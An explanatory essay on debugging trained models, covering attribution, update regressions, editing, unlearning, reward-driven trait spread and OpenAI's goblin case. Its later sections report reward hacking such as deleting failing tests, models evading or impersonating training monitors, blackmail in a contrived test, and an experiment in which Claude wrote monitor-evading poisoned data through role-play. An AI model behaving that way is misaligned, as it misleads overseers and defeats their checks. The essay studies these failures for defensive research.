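Boyd Kane argued that nobody can deduce which training data caused a behaviour, but training-data attribution tries to identify that data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if developers removed or reweighted a training example.

For one gradient step in a small classifier, the calculation is exact. In the earlier two-review example, the step on review A (3 positive words, 2 negative) wrongly raised the score of review B (no positive words, 4 negative):

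change in B's score = learning rate × error on A × overlap between A and B

= 0.1 × 0.5 × (3 × 0 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 1) = 0.45

The last product in the brackets is for the bias. A rise of 0.45 takes B's probability from 0.50 to 0.61, matching the earlier result. We can therefore attribute B's worse score to A, specifically to the negative words and bias the two reviews share.

Large networks require an approximation. One method, called an influence function, replaces the overlap between inputs with an overlap between gradients. It also adjusts for how the loss curves as the weights change. In outline,

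influence ≈ −(gradient of the behaviour) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient of the example's loss)

The curvature of the loss is a table with one entry for every pair of weights. Computing the full table for a large model takes a great deal of computation, so researchers approximate it. They can check their estimates of how training examples affect the model by removing those examples and training again.

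Paulo and colleagues tried to trace emergent misalignment to particular training examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by estimated influence, removed some, and retrained the model 12 times for each condition.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
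|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Attribution found real differences between examples, and it was more useful than a separate harmfulness classifier, since removing the 20 percent of examples the classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect. But no small group of examples accounted for the misalignment. If one had, removing the right fifth of the data should have nearly ended the misalignment, yet the rate fell by only 5 points. Training on a random 5 percent of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set.

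The most influential examples also depended on the model. Rankings from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some correlations were negative for career and education advice. An example that matters greatly for one model may therefore matter little for another, which suggests that the fault does not lie in the example alone.

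Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples mattered more than others. The influential ones tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. Their method also can't show how examples interact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of data attribution is to explain, but in this experiment it ranked examples usefully without explaining much about why they mattered.

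The reliability of data attribution varies from task to task. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that ordinary text search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies of language models in which estimated influence only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. An engineer can use attribution to choose which examples to investigate first, but she needs to retrain the model to find out whether those examples matter.

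### Harmful data that looks harmless

Developers also screen training data for harmful content before using it, but this can stop a failure only if the data contains some sign that it is harmful. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether data could pass a screen and still make a model misaligned. They instructed a Claude model to write such data for a small research model and let the Claude model practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production.

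Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that caused misalignment but that the monitor couldn't recognise as dangerous by reading it, mostly by using fiction and role-play. A clean screening result therefore can't rule out the data as the cause of a failure, so an engineer who still suspects a dataset has to train a model on it and test how that model behaves. The experiment doesn't show how often such data would get through in practice, because the researchers deliberately favoured the attacker and Anthropic uses other defences besides this kind of monitor.

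## Whether a fix removes the failure and leaves the rest alone

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues sum up their experience of maintaining such systems at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, retraining may alter the weights on all the others. Adding or removing an input, or adjusting a training setting, can have the same effect. The programmer in the shop could rule out such side effects by reading one line.

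The rule holds because examples share weights. As in the two-review example, a gradient step on one film review also moves the score of any other, in proportion to the overlap between their inputs. In the film-review classifier, no input is negative and the bias adds 1 to every overlap, so the overlap is always at least 1. A step that raises the score of one favourable review therefore raises the score of every other review, including hostile ones. The rule is literally true of scores, but a verdict changes only if the score crosses the boundary. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 0.5 and an overlap of 1, the other score moves by 0.05, which reverses the verdict only for a review that was very close to the boundary. In a network with many layers, the overlap between two examples can be positive, negative or close to zero, so one correction helps some cases, harms others and barely affects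 the rest.

Patching a model's output instead of changing the model doesn't avoid the problem. Sculley and colleagues describe teams that train a small second model to correct the first one's answers for a slightly different task. The second model depends on the first one's particular mistakes, so when somebody later improves the first model, the corrections no longer fit and the whole system can get worse.

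### Cases that a better model gets wrong

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 cases, and its replacement corrects 500 of those errors but makes 300 new ones. The total falls by 200, to 800.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 8,700 | 300 |
| **Old model wrong** | 500 | 500 |

Accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 percent, but in 3 percent of cases, 300 in all, the new model is wrong where the old one was right. These negative flips make up more than a third of the new model's errors, and a user who relied on the old answers will notice them first.

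Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in image classifiers, meaning images that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. They trained the same network, ResNet-18, twice on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both versions had an error rate of about 30 percent, but replacing one with the other produced negative flips on 6.44 percent of the test images. Upgrading to the larger ResNet-50 lowered the error rate by 4.4 percentage points but still produced negative flips on 4.89 percent of the images.

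To judge such figures, Yan and colleagues compare them with the rate that two unrelated models would produce:

relative flip rate = share of negative flips ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate)

For the 10,000 cases above, this is 0.03 ÷ (0.90 × 0.08), or 0.42. Two models with unrelated errors would have had 720 negative flips instead of 300. Real models have fewer because they tend to get the same cases wrong.

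Text classifiers show the same pattern. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained the language model BERT, changing only the random seed, and found negative flips on 2.32 to 4.17 percent of cases in four tasks. Switching to a larger BERT for detecting duplicate questions raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but made 2.82 percent of cases worse. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that as many as three in ten of an updated model's test errors were negative flips. The random-seed results differ most from ordinary software, because nobody had repaired or broken anything, whereas a programmer who rebuilds the discount program from the same code gets the same prices.

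The same language model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single changed answer between versions may be noise. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels to remove any real difference, the procedure found no reliable changes.

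| Update | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
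| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

These rates are probably higher than most users would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models got many questions right only some of the time. Some of the losses were also superficial. The 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the grader overlooked small differences in formatting. A person might not care about those differences, but a program that parses the answers could break.

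If engineers could tell in advance which cases would flip, they could send those cases to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of openly available models. In one update, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one named the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, measuring how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old model's helped more often. No signal was best for every task and every update.

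Developers can also train a model to avoid negative flips. Yan and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with six times the weight on images that the old model classified correctly. In the upgrade to ResNet-50, this cut negative flips from 4.89 to 2.90 percent but raised the error rate by about half a percentage point. Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks, in both the old and the new version, cut flips to 1.64 percent and improved accuracy, but increased the new version's size from 25 million to 409 million parameters.

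*MUSCLE* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models and reports 40 percent fewer negative flips in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The reduction was only 1 to 5 percent where the old model was much weaker than the new one. All these methods reduce negative flips without eliminating them. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can eliminate them by copying the old model, but the copy would keep all of the old model's errors.

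Going back to the old version can also break cases. In the example of 10,000 cases, it would restore 300 correct answers and lose 500. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, also found that reverting a successful upgrade could break more cases than the upgrade had.

### Edits that accumulate

Model editing changes one fact instead of replacing the whole model. A good edit applies in every context where the new fact matters and in no others. These two aims conflict, as Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* when they taught a Llama model invented words for existing concepts. After training across all the layers, the model used the words correctly in 84.9 percent of new contexts, but it correctly handled only 39.7 percent of look-alike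 cases in which the new meaning should not apply. Training only the early layers raised accuracy on the look-alike cases to 68.0 percent but cut correct use in new contexts to about 41 percent.

Editing methods such as ROME aim only to produce a particular answer to a particular prompt, and their calculation leaves out anything that follows from the new fact. If an edit moves the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden, the model may still answer that its students pay their rent in euros. Most tests check only whether the edit still holds when the question is reworded, which is an easier requirement.

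Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 model in five equal groups. They trained on each edit until the model had learned it, then started the next. At the end, 96 percent of the edits in the last group worked, but only 51 percent of those in the first group still did.

Enough edits can make the whole model collapse. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied two widely used editing methods to Llama 3, one edit at a time. After 2,000 edits, both the edits and the model's general language ability had deteriorated sharply. The researchers attribute this to the accumulation of changes to the weights. In the simplest methods, which ignore earlier edits, the worst-case size of the accumulated change grows in proportion to the number of edits,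 t. In methods that account for earlier edits, it grows only as 1 + log t.

Their own method keeps running totals and uses them after each edit to compute the weights that making all the edits so far at once would have produced, starting from the original model. The worst case then stays constant as the number of edits grows. At 10,000 edits, the logarithmic limit is about ten times as high. In a test on the model Qwen3-8B, 91.3 percent of 10,000 edits worked at the end. The model scored 70.5 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.5 percent after the first 1,000 edits. The edits worked less often on altered prompts, succeeding on 49.0 percent of those from the fact collection CounterFact and 84.5 percent of those from another collection, ZsRE.

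Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning is a simpler remedy. They mix all the edits, go through them several times in small batches, and train only one chosen part of the network. In their largest test, they made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights, and 99.8 percent of the edits worked. General ability fell slightly, from 64.84 to 62.54 percent, but the edits held for only 57.6 percent of reworded questions.

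Both remedies give up independent patches. Each new edit requires solving for all the edits again, so the engineer has to keep a record of every change she has made. In a well-organised program, she could usually fix a new bug without revisiting her earlier fixes.

How much these edits disturb unrelated knowledge is uncertain because the usual test is poor. It compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with a reference list. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave such questions from ZsRE to an unedited Llama 3 model, and its answers agreed with the list only about 33 percent of the time. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B scored just 37.2 percent for preserving unrelated answers in ZsRE. But it had scored 38.2 percent after 1,000 edits, and the unedited Llama model scores about 39 percent when graded token by token.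 The comparison is rough because the models differ, but much of the apparent damage to Qwen3-8B may come from the reference list. A better test, proposed by critics of the usual one, compares the same model's output probabilities before and after the edit.

### Suppressed knowledge and deleted knowledge

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model entirely, such as how to make biological weapons. Methods for doing this are called unlearning. One method runs gradient descent in reverse, raising the loss on text that contains the unwanted knowledge. Another distorts the network's activations on that text. Afterwards the model does badly on questions about the subject, but this could mean either that the knowledge is gone or only that it no longer reaches the output.

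In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning deletes facts from a model or leaves them recoverable. They took a model after unlearning and fine-tuned it on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost. Then they asked it about other lost facts, chosen so that nobody could guess them from the first group. This training could not have restored the second group if unlearning had deleted it, but the model regained 88 percent of its original accuracy on them.

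Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained a model on unrelated data and restored almost all of its earlier performance on the knowledge that unlearning had targeted. Even without this training, rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

A fair test also needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, because any model can learn something from new training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) makes this comparison with small models that play chess. Some had learned to protect a king in check and then lost the skill through unlearning, while others had never learned it. The researchers continued training both groups without any examples of what to do in check. Within 12 training steps, the models that had lost the skill reached scores of 0.81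 to 0.91 for king safety, while the scores of those that had never learned it moved by less than 0.03.

A developer can call a behaviour suppressed if the weights still hold enough of it for the model to relearn it quickly, and deleted if the model relearns it no faster than one that never had it. By this standard, the usual unlearning methods mostly suppress behaviours. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the internals of models before and after unlearning and found little change in the first two-thirds of the layers and most of the change in the late layers, close to the output.

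Slow relearning is weaker evidence than fast relearning, though, because a model can be slow to recover a behaviour it still partly retains. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then, through fine-tuning, stopped using some of its rules. They relearned most of the rules faster than a new network could, at least if the fine-tuning had been short. But they were slower than a new network to relearn the rules at the lowest level of the grammar, because training first had to undo the suppression.

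*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that comes closer to deletion because it doesn't reuse the old weights. It trains a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the outputs of a model that has undergone unlearning. The new network copies that model's behaviour, including the gaps, but relearns the missing knowledge much more slowly than that model does. The drawback is that the developer has to train a second network.

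These experiments concern deliberate unlearning, but they are also relevant to everyday repairs. An engineer who fine-tunes a model until a failure stops has probably suppressed the failure without removing it. It may come back if a colleague later fine-tunes the model for another purpose, even on unrelated data.

### When clean data makes things worse

Another natural fix is to add good examples to a dataset to dilute the bad ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can have the opposite effect. They fine-tuned small language models on examples from a source with a particular trait, such as always answering in German. The examples contained no German, but each included the same incidental detail. Training on these examples alone had little or no effect. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind without that detail, the model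 began to show the trait, but only when a prompt contained the detail. In the German experiment, the share of such prompts that got a German answer rose from zero to 72 percent.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the task and the detail always appear together in the original examples, so training can link the trait to either one, and tends to link it to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, which rules out the task and leaves the detail. The two film-review classifiers had a similar ambiguity between positive words and exclamation marks, which one review with only an exclamation mark would have resolved.

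The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the original examples, and it was weak or absent with unrelated data. It appeared with misaligned behaviour as well as with harmless traits. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and an image classifier on datasets built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident. A batch of data can pass an engineer's test by itself and still cause a failure as part of a larger set. A repaired model may also pass every test that leaves out the detail.

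### What a passing regression test proves

A passing regression test proves that this version of the shop's program charges £38 for ten notebooks, and the program will keep doing so until somebody changes the code or what it runs on. The test doesn't prove that the rest of the program is correct. But the programmer can also read the comparison in the code and see that the result holds for every order of ten items.

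Passing a test once proves much less about a language model than about ordinary software. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an AI agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next without any change to the system. Ordinary software has such "flaky" tests too, but programmers can usually treat them as defects to repair. A handful of runs can easily miss a rare failure, such as cheating. An engineer would need about 300 passes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 percent.

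Those 300 passes would cover only one prompt. If she made the model choose its most probable token every time, as Sheng and Lu did, one run per prompt would be enough. But she still couldn't infer what the model does with a different wording, because there is no line of code she can read that handles both. She also can't test the network piece by piece. Xie and colleagues note that unit tests depend on dividing a program into functions that each do a separate job, and a network has no such division.

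*CASPER* (2026) therefore recommends testing groups of related cases, which it calls slices, instead of single cases. In the film-review classifier, one slice might be sarcastic reviews. The engineer would set a minimum accuracy for that slice and check every new version against it. A pass supports the claim that the new version's accuracy on sarcastic reviews meets her minimum. It doesn't show that any particular sarcastic review still gets the right verdict, since repairs can offset negative flips within the slice.

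Exact regression tests remain possible for the code around a model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every unpredictable event in an agent's run, including the model's responses. After an incident, an engineer can run her corrected code against the recorded responses and get the same result every time. In a trial with six recorded failures, every test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Such a test shows that the new code handles the recorded responses, but the model may respond differently on the next run.

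## Failures produced by the training objective

Repairs and regression tests deal with one behaviour at a time, but a training run produces all of a network's behaviours together. The training objective, the data and the optimiser (the procedure that turns the objective into changes to the weights, such as gradient descent) can together favour weights that produce a failure, even when each works as its designers intended.

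The two views lead to different predictions. If the objective, data and optimiser favour a failure, retraining from new random starting weights should usually produce it again. Patching the finished network should not prevent the failure in the next network trained the same way. Changing the objective, the data or the optimiser should change how often the failure occurs, even if the engineer finds no mistake in any of them. Language models that guess birthdays fit this description, and so does Pomerleau's network, since steering by the grass lowered its total error.

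Taken loosely, though, the view can be applied to any failure, because training shapes everything a network does. That includes failures that start with a mistake in the code, as with the double-counted film reviews. An engineer should therefore check the data and the serving software for ordinary bugs before attributing a failure to the objective.

### How a trait spreads without a reward

Reinforcement learning offers a way to put the view into numbers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ask what happens to a trait that the reward signal ignores. A trait can be anything measurable about an answer, such as whether it mentions a goblin. Let s be an answer's score for the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. Then

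change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain more probability than answers without it. The full formula has a second term for traits inside the network, because their measured values can shift as the weights change. This term is zero for traits that anyone can read from the text. Biologists know the formula as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a trait's average value from one generation to the next.

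Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, and one training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and that of each wrong answer by 0.8.

| Kind of answer | Share before the step | ω | Share after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mentions a goblin | 3% | 1.2 | 3.6% |
| Wrong, mentions a goblin | 1% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Correct, no goblin | 47% | 1.2 | 56.4% |
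| Wrong, no goblin | 49% | 0.8 | 39.2% |

The share of answers that mention goblins rises from 4 to 4.4 percent, although the reward never depended on goblins and every answer was scored correctly. The share rises because answers that mentioned goblins happened to be correct more often than the others. If half of the original 4 percent had been correct and half wrong, the share would have stayed the same.

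Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They first demonstrated it in an artificial task with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They kept the reward the same in every run but varied the correlation between an irrelevant trait and the rewarded quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Training could not create the trait if no answer had it to begin with.

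They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10 to 90 percent across training runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model towards that answer, and the formula's estimate closely matched the measured change over 100 training steps.

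The formula holds exactly by definition for traits of this kind, so the match mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of answers. The formula also requires ω, which nobody knows until the step is over, so an engineer can use it to explain why a trait has spread but not to predict which trait will spread.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at real forecasts, made from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning begins. In the training method it covers, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage measures how far its reward exceeds the group's average. In each batch, a behaviour gains

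change in log-weight = learning constant × share of answers with the behaviour × their average advantage

A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning partly predicted its frequency afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Combining the starting frequency with the advantage gave better predictions. The developers compared predicted gains with actual ones across 318 training runs. To use this method, an engineer still has to think of the behaviour and measure it beforehand.

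### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a failure that nobody had anticipated. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

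The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. A second investigation found that Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did. The investigators reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

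They suspected the training that taught the model to adopt personalities. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, it gave higher scores to the outputs with either word.

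That explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of all mentions came from responses without that personality. The investigators tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the personality training to the model's general behaviour.

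OpenAI also described a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model began mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI then fine-tuned on some of the model's outputs, which reinforced the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

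OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed the goblins, so OpenAI added a prompt instruction that suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans six named creatures and all other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex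 without the instruction, for anyone who wants the goblins back.

### Why removing the reward doesn't undo the habit

Two simplified calculations show how a small preference can spread this far. The numbers are invented because OpenAI published relative changes rather than the share of answers that contained a goblin.

Suppose each round of training triples the odds that an answer contains the word, and the answers from each round serve as examples for the next.

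| | Odds of a goblin | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| After one round | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| After two rounds | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| After three rounds | 27 to 99 | 21% |

A fourth round would bring the share to 45 percent. If the developer deletes the reward after the third round instead, the growth stops, but 21 percent of the next model's training examples contain goblins, so it produces them at the same rate. Getting back to 1 percent requires cutting the odds by a factor of 27, using a method such as filtering the examples or penalising the word. Real training is less regular. For example, the formula in the *Beam* report makes the push proportional to how common the behaviour already is, so a rare word would spread more slowly at first.

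The other calculation concerns the spread beyond the persona. The number z in the film-review classifier is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that the log-odds of a goblin has two adjustable terms:

log-odds = shared term + persona term

The persona term counts only when the Nerdy prompt is present. Initially, the shared term is −4.6 and the persona term is 0, so goblins appear in 1 percent of answers with or without the prompt. The developer then trains only on Nerdy examples. Both terms contribute to every example, so the gradient rule moves them equally. If each rises by 1.1, goblins appear in 8 percent of answers with the persona and 3 percent without it. Without the persona, the log-odds still rise half as much, even though every training example included the persona. If the developer retires the persona, the shared term stays at −3.5 and goblins still appear in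 3 percent of answers.

OpenAI's investigators saw more spread than the illustration shows. For a rare word, nearly equal proportional increases mean nearly equal rises in log-odds, so almost all of the change must have been shared. The illustration would produce the same result if it had more shared terms. With nine shared terms and one persona term, 90 percent of the rise would appear without the persona. A real network may be closer to that case, since most of its weights help to produce every kind of answer.

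Filtering the examples to break the loop often works badly. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The fine-tuning examples were answers written by a teacher model. For small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different model removed both traits, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. One possible explanation is that the other examples still contain very mild versions of a trait, which a filter is unlikely to catch. A word is easier to filter than a disposition because a text search can find every instance, although a search for goblins alone would have missed the pigeons.

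### Whether a bad reward is a bug

A programmer could object that the goblins did come from a faulty part, the reward signal, which OpenAI found and deleted. The Decoder calls it a "faulty reward signal", and OpenAI writes of finding the "root cause".

Much of the case supports this reading. Like the programmer in the shop, the investigators guessed at a cause and tested the guess. They settled on one component out of many, which OpenAI had not meant to favour creatures. This is locate-and-delete debugging applied to the training program, where Cao and colleagues recommend looking, instead of to the network.

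The habit's survival doesn't refute the objection, because ordinary bugs can also leave damage behind. If the discount program had saved wrong totals to the shop's accounts, the programmer would have had to repair those records separately after correcting the comparison, just as OpenAI had to clean its training data and train a new model. But she could list every affected order, while nobody can list the weights that the goblin reward changed and restore their old values.

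GPT-5.5's goblins are also weak evidence against the repair. The model's training began before the investigators found the cause, so the repair came too late for it. A fair test would be a model trained from the beginning without the reward and on filtered data. OpenAI's account predates any such result, and public reporting on its later GPT-6 models doesn't establish whether they still have the habit.

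The word "faulty" is another problem for the objection. The signal was supposed to reward a playful style, and creature metaphors are playful. OpenAI concedes that a single goblin in an answer "could be harmless, even charming", so a judge could reasonably have given each of those answers a high score. The goblins appeared too often, but nobody had specified an acceptable rate, and people recognised the need for one only after the model had exceeded it.

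Removing the preference for goblins also leaves the reward's other preferences in place. Any score for playfulness will be higher, on average, for answers with certain words, jokes or sentence patterns, so each of these will tend to spread, according to the covariance formula. Some of these habits may be more serious than a verbal tic, like the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. Unlike the shop's pricing rule, a playfulness score has no correct version free of unintended correlations, so a developer can remove only those that somebody notices.

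Whether a reward counts as a bug depends on whether anyone could have stated, before training, the rule it breaks. A grader that reads the wrong column of an answer sheet violates a rule its programmer already had in mind, so correcting it is ordinary debugging. The goblin reward falls between that case and a failure in which no part is faulty. The investigators found the right component by treating the habit as a bug. The training objective explains why the habit spread beyond the persona and outlasted it.

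### Blocking one behaviour at a time

Developers who notice an unwanted behaviour may keep the objective and add a penalty for that behaviour. If the behaviour scored best before the penalty, the search for a high score will tend to settle on whatever most resembles it without triggering the penalty. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the nearest unblocked strategy.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine, then to drugs not on the banned list. When they ban all psychoactive drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to administer them, then to pay humans to do so, and finally to advertise heroin to willing customers.

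Suppose a coding model's average reward is 1.00 for copying the expected answers into its program, 0.98 for deleting the failing tests, and 0.70 for solving the problem honestly, which sometimes fails. If a developer penalises copying to encourage honest work, deleting the tests then has the highest reward. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* makes the general point that a behaviour developers need to ban probably scored highly.

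The argument holds only if something searches for high-scoring options and there are too many similar options for the developers to list. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is nearly equivalent. The developers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programmers have one because the rules define checkmate, so they don't need an endless series of patches.

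Yudkowsky calls a problem patch-resistant if, given what researchers currently know, simple repairs of this kind seem likely to fail. Such a problem may still have a solution. Someone could believe that an AI that fully understood human values would need no patches, but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

Language models learn from rewards that only approximate what developers want, and developers add penalties for particular kinds of cheating. A commenter on the Arbital page agrees with the reasoning but doubts that it matters. He argues that sensible developers would never build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". That prediction has not held up well. The model also doesn't have to plan like the imaginary AI, because training itself searches by trying many answers and reinforcing the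 ones that score well.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to penalise reward hacking, which it defines as earning a high reward without doing the task in the intended way. Developers can have an automatic monitor read a model's work during training and penalise any hack it finds. But the monitor misses some hacks, and these still earn the full reward. In earlier experiments, models learned hacks too subtle for the monitor to detect, or impersonated the monitor. A monitor that works well early in training can therefore stop detecting hacks later on.

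Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a known location, a set of extra weights attached to the model. When the monitor flags a hack, the gradient step may change only these weights, which the developers delete after training. Because the monitor's verdict never affects the reward, training does not favour hacks that escape it. Deleting the extra weights reduced or stopped hacking, including hacks the monitor could not detect, while the model kept its improvement on the intended task. The deletion probably affected undetected hacks because they shared weights with the detected ones, much as the two film reviews did.

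This is the best case so far for removing a behaviour by deleting part of a network, but the engineers didn't have to find that part because they assigned the behaviour to it before training began, as Anthropic did with dual-use knowledge in its modular pretraining. The models trained in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) had 135 million to 8 billion weights. In a further test, a model with 32 billion weights learned from the recorded work of stronger models that had cheated, but did not learn to cheat. Hu and colleagues caution that their experiments used small models and simple monitors. The method also needs a monitor that recognises some of the hacks, so it could not have confined the goblins before somebody noticed them.

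### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

Learning to reward hack on some tasks can change how a model behaves on others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training on overt hacks made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training, a result related to emergent misalignment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a model learning to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task.

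One remedy is inoculation prompting. Developers ask for the hack in the training prompt, so a model that hacks is following instructions. The control experiment whose prompts asked for insecure code worked in a similar way. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial because it can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

Developers can also use the spread. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved results on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

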